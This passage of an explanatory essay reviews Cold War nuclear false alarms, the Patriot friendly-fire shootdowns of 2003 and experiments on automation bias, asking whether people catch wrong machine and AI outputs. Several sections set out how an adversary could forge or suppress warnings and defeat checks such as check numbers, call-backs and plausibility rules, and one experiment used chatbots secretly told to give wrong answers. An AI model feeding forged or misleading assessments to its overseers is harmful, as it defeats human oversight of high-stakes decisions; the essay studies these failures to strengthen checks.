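On 3 October 1979, a month before the test-data alert, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Odom took the call at 4 a.m. and described it that day in a memo to Brzezinski. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) states that the radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast.

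The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started another type of emergency call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. He wrote that he could have connected Carter instantly, but that the president would have had only uncertain data.

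The March alert began when Soviet forces launched four missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Early in a flight, the warning system could estimate only a range of possible impact points, known as a threat fan. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

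The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March (Hart and Goldwater date it to 15 March). It ended five minutes later, when further tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post was already rolling.

Odom thought convening the conference was prudent, even though quicker analysis might have avoided it. GAO later judged that the November and June failures were preventable, but that real objects could again cause false launch reports because no system can cover every exception.

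### What stopped each alert

The November and June alerts both ended because officers compared NORAD's output with data directly from the sensors. The comparison worked because the false data entered the chain after the sensors, and the satellites and some radars also sent data directly to all four command posts. Other radars reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by those radars, its officers had no direct radar data to check this against, but the satellites should have detected so many launches. Dual phenomenology therefore helped even though neither kind of sensor was at fault.

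Officers could also call the sensor sites. By 1985, NORAD's command director routinely contacted sites around the world for every foreign missile launch while the Pentagon started a missile display conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). A call-back can expose a false message inserted between the sensor and the command post. It does much less against a mistaken or deceived sensor, because the staff at the site will truthfully confirm the detection. On 3 October, a call to Mount Hebo would have confirmed that the radar had reported a missile, and only a second radar and time could show that the report was wrong.

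Random errors were also easier to recognise than a careful forgery would have been. Hart and Goldwater report that officers rejected the June warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. An adversary who sent the same realistic attack data to every post would have removed the last two clues. The November test data came close to this by showing a simulated full-scale attack on several posts' screens at once, but the sensor check still exposed them. To defeat that check, an adversary would also have had to falsify the direct sensor data.

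The senators raised the possibility that a real attack could follow a period of false data. They doubted that officers busy tracing an error would have recognised it. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

### What changed afterwards

After November, Brown banned connections between the test computer and the main system unless everyone concerned was told in advance. He told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Within four months, test data had passed as real twice more, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

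On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site misidentified one simulated missile as real during a test. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position and sent test data as real. NORAD called a missile display conference within minutes each time, and no forces moved. The technical separation between test and live data had failed again in the second test, but staff had notified all users 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open, so the people receiving the data knew that a test was under way.

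The lasting solution was to move testing out of Cheyenne Mountain to a separate NORAD test facility, which began operating in September 1980. The facility was approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

After the June alerts, NORAD stopped including missile counts, set to zero, in its line-check messages. The new messages contained only the status of the line, and an alarm at NORAD went off if its equipment sent a real missile warning. Officers there also got a display of what they were sending to the other posts. Engineers added a check number, calculated from each message, to reveal accidental changes. This works well against a faulty chip but offers little protection against sabotage, because an attacker who can rewrite a message can also recalculate an ordinary check number. All the command centres also kept a secure telephone connection open so that people could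 quickly overrule a false display.

The most important change was to the rules for alerting bomber crews. Previously, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of a missile attack. In June, the Joint Chiefs directed that no forces should move or raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes SAC's rule slightly differently, stating that SAC would not change posture until NORAD had stated its confidence in the system or direct sensor data had arrived. Hart and Goldwater add that the duty officer had to compare the two sources "under most conditions", which allowed exceptions.

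This rule makes it harder to induce a false alarm, because a false message from NORAD's computers is no longer enough to start the bombers' engines. Like other rules that require agreement, it also makes a true alarm easier to delay, and bombers may have only a few minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's June response for this reason, arguing that starting the engines protected the planes without sending them to attack.

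Other problems took longer to fix. Four Air Force commands managed the system together, and the senators wanted one commander to take charge of its resources. They also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was happening to remain separate from those who would respond to it. GAO blamed the computer upgrade's troubles on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the system still used incompatible computers.

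### How close the alerts came to war

Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the June incidents had brought the United States close to nuclear war. No missile attack conference had ever taken place, and after bombers started their engines, senior leaders would still have had to make many more decisions before sending them to attack. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, similarly told the secretary of state that the computer served only as a burglar alarm and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

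Others thought the alerts came much closer to disaster. Kimball ranks November 1979 among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a weaker claim than saying they nearly caused a war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false warning, or if relations had been in crisis. Sagan also criticised defence officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the organisation's design.

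The record supports the senators on what happened in June, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. There were only four threat assessment conferences, and even if each had a one-in-two chance of escalating, there would have been a 6% chance that none did. All four also took place in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt a sudden mass attack.

The president may have been close to being involved even though there was no missile attack conference. If Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was about to call Carter. Carter would probably have heard within minutes that the sensors had detected nothing, but Brzezinski's call would have reached him outside the formal sequence of conferences.

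Officials were less confident in private than their public statements suggested. After the November alert, Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed. In June he wrote that the latest failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious, though he remained confident that people would prevent an irreversible mistake.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a June memo to Brzezinski, Odom called for an outside investigation because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problem alone. He also wanted forces and command systems that could survive an attack, so that a president would not have to respond in the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed. The false alarms added to existing concern in the White House about command and warning systems, according to the Office of the Historian's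 *Preface* to the State Department's published records. That summer, Carter signed new directives on keeping the government running during a war and on the use of nuclear weapons.

US safeguards could not control how Soviet officers would interpret American planes preparing for war. After the November alert, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington's reply called the complaint inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, considered that reply insulting and was troubled by complacency about false alerts. After the June alerts, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert and set off a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

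## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported five missiles launched from the United States. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Both false alarms were accidents. In the US alerts of November 1979 and June 1980, officers identified false data by comparing them with what the sensors had detected. That comparison could not resolve the 1983 and 1995 alarms, because the sensors had detected something real and people had to work out what it was.

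### How sunlight became five missiles

The Soviet infrared satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had to distinguish rocket exhaust from sunlight reflected by clouds and snow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the designers tried to keep reflected sunlight from reaching the sensors. Each satellite climbed to about 32,000 km above northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. A rising missile would stand out against black space, while reflected sunlight had to cross a long stretch of lower atmosphere, which absorbs most of it at the wavelengths the sensors probably used.

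Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a line between it and the sun. Close to an equinox, high clouds on that line can reflect sunlight towards the satellite like mirrors instead of scattering it, and they lie above much of the air that would normally absorb the light. The computer reported one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the sun.

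In this reconstruction, Forden and colleagues assume that the clouds were there. Their account fits the official inquiry, which reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in another type of orbit to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. The two satellites did not provide dual phenomenology, but a reflection that dazzled one would miss the other.

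### What Petrov knew

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, south of Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and after the fifth reported launch it changed the message to "missile strike". Petrov said that each detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that he became suspicious because the signal passed them all so clearly. If the checks all examined light detected by the same satellite, passing 29 of them was not much better evidence than passing a few.

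Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. His briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The satellite system, which the Soviet Union had accepted for service only nine months earlier, was known to give false alarms. He also thought an attack without warning was unlikely, despite the tension that autumn. Operators who checked the satellite's visual images could not confirm a launch.

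Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that ground radar showed no attack, but this was probably not yet evidence either way. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites extended this to perhaps 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes after a satellite alert, even a real missile would have been below the radars' horizon. Russia Matters says Petrov had 10 minutes to decide. If these figures are right, the radars would have shown nothing by then whether or not an attack was under way. Petrov also told the BBC that "satellite radar operators" had seen nothing, but he may have meant the people checking the visual images.

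He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain at the time, and 30 years later he said the odds had been 50-50. He knew he had been right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

### What the record supports

Hardly any Soviet documents about the event are public. Most of what is known comes from Petrov's interviews and the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence forces. A semi-official history that may describe the same alarm dates it to July.

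According to Podvig, the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and it appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov did not confirm the alarm, and sent his own assessment after it. Popular accounts say instead that he kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC wrote that he decided not to report the launches, and PBS that he refused to pass on the alert.

At least three command centres above his could have rejected the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff would have set up a conference call with the political leadership. At that stage, the call could have produced at most a "preliminary command", which makes it technically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. The Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, meaning before any enemy warhead had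 exploded. Its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, because its radars could not detect an attack early enough and it expected enough of its missiles to survive one.

This contradicts the BBC's statement that Soviet protocol called for retaliation after such a warning. Podvig has become slightly less confident about the lower levels of the chain. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), he called it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 only likely. He also found no evidence that senior officers were ready to believe the alarm, though so few documents are available that such evidence might not have surfaced.

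Senior Soviet officials might have found the 1983 alarm more plausible than Petrov did. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that some senior officials feared a Western first strike in 1983.

Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have confirmed the attack. Podvig describes two other Soviet accidents that suggest otherwise. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. In January 1978, a radar commander in the Far East who was showing the system to a visiting party official ran the live computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of an apparent attack from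 China, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land. Neither accident shows what another officer would have done in Petrov's place, but other Soviet officers were also willing to disbelieve a computer.

### A rocket that resembled a Trident

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. More than 600 research rockets had flown from the site, but this was the largest. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it.

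Forden and colleagues explain why the radar could have mistaken the Norwegian rocket for a Trident, a nuclear missile that the US Navy launches from submarines. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, trailing behind at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then matched the height and speed of a Trident's second stage. The nosecone also came off at an altitude similar to a Trident's.

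The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could blind Russia's radars just before a larger attack, so even a single missile flying away from Russia could be the start of a war. If Trident missiles followed from the Atlantic, they could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them.

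### The notice that went missing

Governments announce rocket launches in advance to prevent this kind of mistake, and Norway had announced this one in several ways. Higgins reports in *How Boris saved the Kremlin* that Norway's Foreign Ministry sent a note to all embassies in Oslo about a month before the launch. Norway also posted a notice on the international air-traffic network, and on launch day it broadcast the time and place to ships and informed regional air-traffic controllers.

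The note to the embassies, dated 21 December 1994, gave the landing areas and described the Black Brant as a four-stage rocket. The launch depended on scientific conditions, so instead of a date the note gave a period of almost four weeks, with a seven-hour window each morning.

The warning seems to have got lost inside the Russian government. A Foreign Ministry official said in The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice* that his ministry had passed it to the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December. The Defence Ministry would not comment, and the official had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received the warning. It is also possible that the military received it but, after 600 uneventful launches, nobody noticed that this rocket would be much bigger.

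Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident. When Norway launched another research rocket in January 1999, Russia detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999) reported.

An adversary could issue a false notice of a research flight to disguise a missile, so operators have to check that the rocket follows the announced path. If they do, notices can prevent false alarms, and a false notice is unlikely to suppress a real alarm.

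### How far the warning rose

The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. This is the terminal that connects the president with military commanders in a nuclear emergency. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals, and that together they had tracked the rocket from beginning to end.

Podvig doubts this story, though many Western accounts accept it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the next day. Podvig thinks the alarm probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but not the president. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that it did reach the suitcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases.

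Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects these accounts, also describes why Russian officials might have exaggerated. The war in Chechnya had embarrassed the Russian military, and the services that ran the warning system were trying to stop the missile forces from taking it over. Higgins reported within days that some Western military observers in Moscow suspected Yeltsin of inventing the story.

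The public alarm arose separately, more than six hours after the rocket had landed, when an unnamed military source told the news agency Interfax that Russia had shot down a combat missile. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) reports that the story briefly pushed up the dollar. Interfax corrected the story about 50 minutes later.

Tracking the rocket resolved the radar alarm. According to Forden and colleagues, Russian leaders reportedly followed it for roughly 10 minutes, until it was near its highest point. By then it was clearly heading towards Spitsbergen, and it never came within 185 miles of the Russian border. Russia's satellites could also confirm that no missiles had left the American fields, which made it unlikely that the rocket was meant to blind the radars for an attack from there. The satellites could not rule out a submarine attack,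 because they did not cover the oceans.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian Defence Ministry research institute, saw no danger. Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10 and said there had been far more serious incidents during the Cold War. Podvig's judgement is better supported, because Pry's depends on Yeltsin's story about the suitcase. Even if that story is true, opening the suitcase was several steps away from a launch, and Russian procedure was to wait for explosions.

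Russia may no longer be so patient. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision adds massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that actual procedures have changed little, but says that a move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Russia may also have less of the satellite coverage that helped in 1995. According to headlines in the *Blog archive* of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, the satellite system seemed to be down to three satellites in March 2025 and was "not in good shape" that December.

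### What surviving cases can prove

Petrov's decision in 1983 shows that a person under great pressure can reject a false alarm that a system reports with high confidence. People often cite it as proof that a human should check the machine, but it cannot show how often people would reject such an alarm.

Near misses end without disaster by definition, so their outcomes don't show whether the chance of disaster each time was one in a million or one in three. The famous cases are also only some of those that occurred, and the case of the lone officer who defied a computer is remembered partly because it makes a good story. Podvig notes that alarms reached the Soviet General Staff with some regularity, and most of the people who dealt with them are unknown.

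These cases also include no real attacks. An officer who rejected every missile warning without looking at it would have been right in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. That record provides no evidence of the officer's hit rate, which can only be measured on true warnings.

On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates in Hawaii, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw a very large group of aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away. Lockard tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that headquarters told him the planes were friendly B-17 bombers. They were part of a force of 353 Japanese aircraft that went on to attack Pearl Harbor. Headquarters reasoned much as Petrov did, preferring a harmless explanation because an attack seemed so unlikely, but here the radar was working and human judgement suppressed a true alarm.

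Broader evidence suggests that Petrov's doubt was unusual. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. The judgements did not involve live alarms, so they cannot predict how a duty officer would behave, but they are a far larger sample than the few well-known false alarms.

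### A false signal designed to be believed

Petrov's strongest argument was that the warning did not look like a real attack. To illustrate why this worked, suppose an officer at first considers an alarm equally likely to be true or false. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but half of all natural errors would show about that many, a warning of five missiles lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 2%.

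If the screen shows hundreds of missiles, as it would in 90% of real attacks but only 1% of natural errors, the probability of a real attack rises from 50% to about 99%. But if the alternative to a real attack is a forgery, and a forger would also show hundreds of missiles 90% of the time, the count provides no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. An officer who does not suspect a forger will still believe it is about 99%.

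Forden told PBS that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes that unlikely, but so many apparent launches would certainly have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt. Some of his other reasons would hold up better than others against a deliberate attacker.

| Reason for doubt | Would it help expose a forged attack? |
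|---|---|
| Only five missiles | No, because the forger chooses the number |
| A new and unreliable system | Less as the system builds up a good record |
| No reason to expect war that night | Not if the forger waits for a crisis |
| No launch on the visual images | Yes if only the computer's verdict is false, but not if the forger also deceives the visual sensor |
| Nothing on radar after 15 minutes | Yes, unless the forger also deceives the radar |

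The most reliable checks compare the alarm with evidence that the forger may not control. In November 1979, direct sensor data showed that even the full-scale attack on the screens was false. Such evidence may arrive late, as the radar evidence would have in 1983.

An adversary can also exploit a plausibility rule to suppress a true alarm. If officers believe that nobody starts a war with five missiles, an attacker could start with five so that the officers dismiss the warning. The 1995 rocket alarmed Russia because a single missile might have been sent to blind its radars, and an officer following Petrov's rule would have dismissed that missile. War on the Rocks describes another method, in which an adversary persuades operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Operators who already think an attack is unlikely would be inclined to believe this.

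A person can judge plausibility only from what the system displays. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that US officers in 1980 gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers, even though direct sensor data showed no attack. The essay raises the question of what they would have done if a sophisticated AI program had instead produced an assessment of the whole situation. Calling the command centre that sent the assessment might not help, because the staff there might not know how the program had reached its conclusion.

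## Whether people catch a wrong machine output

Officers rejected the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and anyone who puts a person in charge of an AI warning system is counting on that person to do the same. People can misjudge a machine's output in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without checking it adequately. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

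*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which automation bias leads someone to act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which it leads someone not to act because the machine raised no alert. An induced false alarm does harm only if people make an error of commission, while an attacker who suppresses an alarm is hoping for an error of omission.

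Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Teaching operators to distrust machines in general would therefore not make them safe.

### What a real check requires

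To catch a wrong output, a person needs information that did not come through the same machine and enough time to look at it. They also need the authority to stop the process and must not expect to be punished for using it.

Without separate information, an operator can judge only whether the output looks plausible, and an attacker will make sure it does. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that operators overestimate a warning system's accuracy when they no longer see its raw data. Operators who read a radar screen learn how ambiguous the signals can be. If they see only "attack" or "no attack", they mostly learn that the system is right, because the correct answer is "no attack" almost every day.

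Authority and punishment affect whether people check a warning, because checking takes time. If officers face disgrace for delaying a true warning but no penalty for passing on a false one, passing everything on is safer for them.

### Experiments with aircraft and chatbots

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

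Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the 25% peak as overconfidence among beginners.

These figures are weak evidence of whether people catch errors, because they count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

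*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tests this more directly, in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered reasoning puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one. Those who could consult it did so on more than half of the questions.

In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The difference in accuracy between a right and a wrong chatbot was large by convention, with a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.81. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes that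 participants with a chatbot also became more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell by much less, probably because some did not ask the chatbot and others would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

### Future officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age who had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft.

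The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the totals include trials where the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for factors such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

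Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, in 2022, when AI was less familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, but adjusting for skill did not eliminate the original difference.

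The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it counts anyone who did not switch to the advice as rejecting it, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had already given the right answer. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials in total. The paper counts 1,592, so it can hardly have left out the many trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

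### How far the participants resemble watch officers

The cadets most resemble watch officers, but they were students in an introductory course, and their survey took a median of 12 minutes. A watch officer may sit through months of uneventful shifts before an alarm that matters.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, while a working warning system is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Real officers may therefore be more trusting than the experiments suggest, and an attacker who rarely tampers with the output would benefit from the system's good record.

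The aircraft studies also differed in making participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who sees the machine's output first has no earlier judgement to compare it with. Answering first may partly explain why participants in the aircraft studies followed wrong advice less often than those in the chatbot experiments, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

The aircraft studies could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to change their answer in rounds where they received no recommendation. The studies therefore provide no estimate of how often officers would notice a suppressed alarm.

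Armed forces could measure these things in their own staff. But in March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units accidentally shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

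On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. They covered many types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado's descent matched the criteria.

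The crew had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent a coded query to the Tornado's transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. But the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's main check repeated part of the evidence behind the classification.

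The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. They also had not received the codes for a second type of transponder query, although a transponder without power could not have answered that either. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

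Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, so they had a strong personal reason not to wait.

Commanders then kept launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but would not fire until a person had double-checked the target. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

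Accounts of the cause differ. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the accidents, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference had produced a false missile track. In this account, an officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the jet.

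US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead says that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile. Each group's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch. In this version, the three groups agreed, though none had evidence from outside the Patriot system. The second check failed in Hawley's account because the officer did not understand what the order would do.

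### What the inquiries blamed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post for not stopping the missile after launch, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

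The wider causes went back years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, and that operators' training never covered this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines that seldom required judgement. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

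Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and so had an interest in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving the operators more control.

The board's figures help explain why that trust was misplaced. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, an excellent hit rate. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same period, so the two shootdowns were about one for every 20,000 flights. Yet two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft, a false-alarm ratio of 18%. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know that ratio and could not infer it from the system's success against missiles.

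### What the usual remedies achieve

One common proposal is to display how reliable the machine is. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing. The label made almost no difference in the comparable public sample. It also had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but that would be true only if the label were accurate.

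The same applies to an attack on a well-tested system, because the test results will not reflect the tampering. The model's confidence score for each case is no safer to rely on, since an attacker who can change the verdict may be able to change the score too. In 1983, Petrov's computer rated a false alert's reliability as "highest".

According to a 2025 review of automation bias and explainable AI by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Even a clear explanation from a compromised model would not provide independent evidence.

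Practice with wrong outputs is better supported by evidence, but its effect is limited. Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each one whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education says the payment and feedback made participants far more likely to override the chatbot's errors, but the paper reports that wrong chatbot answers still lowered accuracy. Watch officers rarely get such immediate feedback outside a simulator.

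After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for, which are the kind an attacker would try to create.

Training can also lapse. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg accidentally shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

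### Why a second reader of the same summary adds little

Organisations often respond to errors by requiring a second person to approve the result. How much this helps depends on what the second person can see. Suppose that the two people work separately, that half of an AI's false summaries contain a visible flaw, such as an impossible date, and that a careful reader notices 80% of those flaws. Nobody can detect the other half without the original data. Suppose also that someone who checks the original data catches 80% of all false summaries. These numbers are illustrative.

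| Who checks | Ordinary false summaries caught | Forgeries without a visible flaw caught |
|---|---|---|
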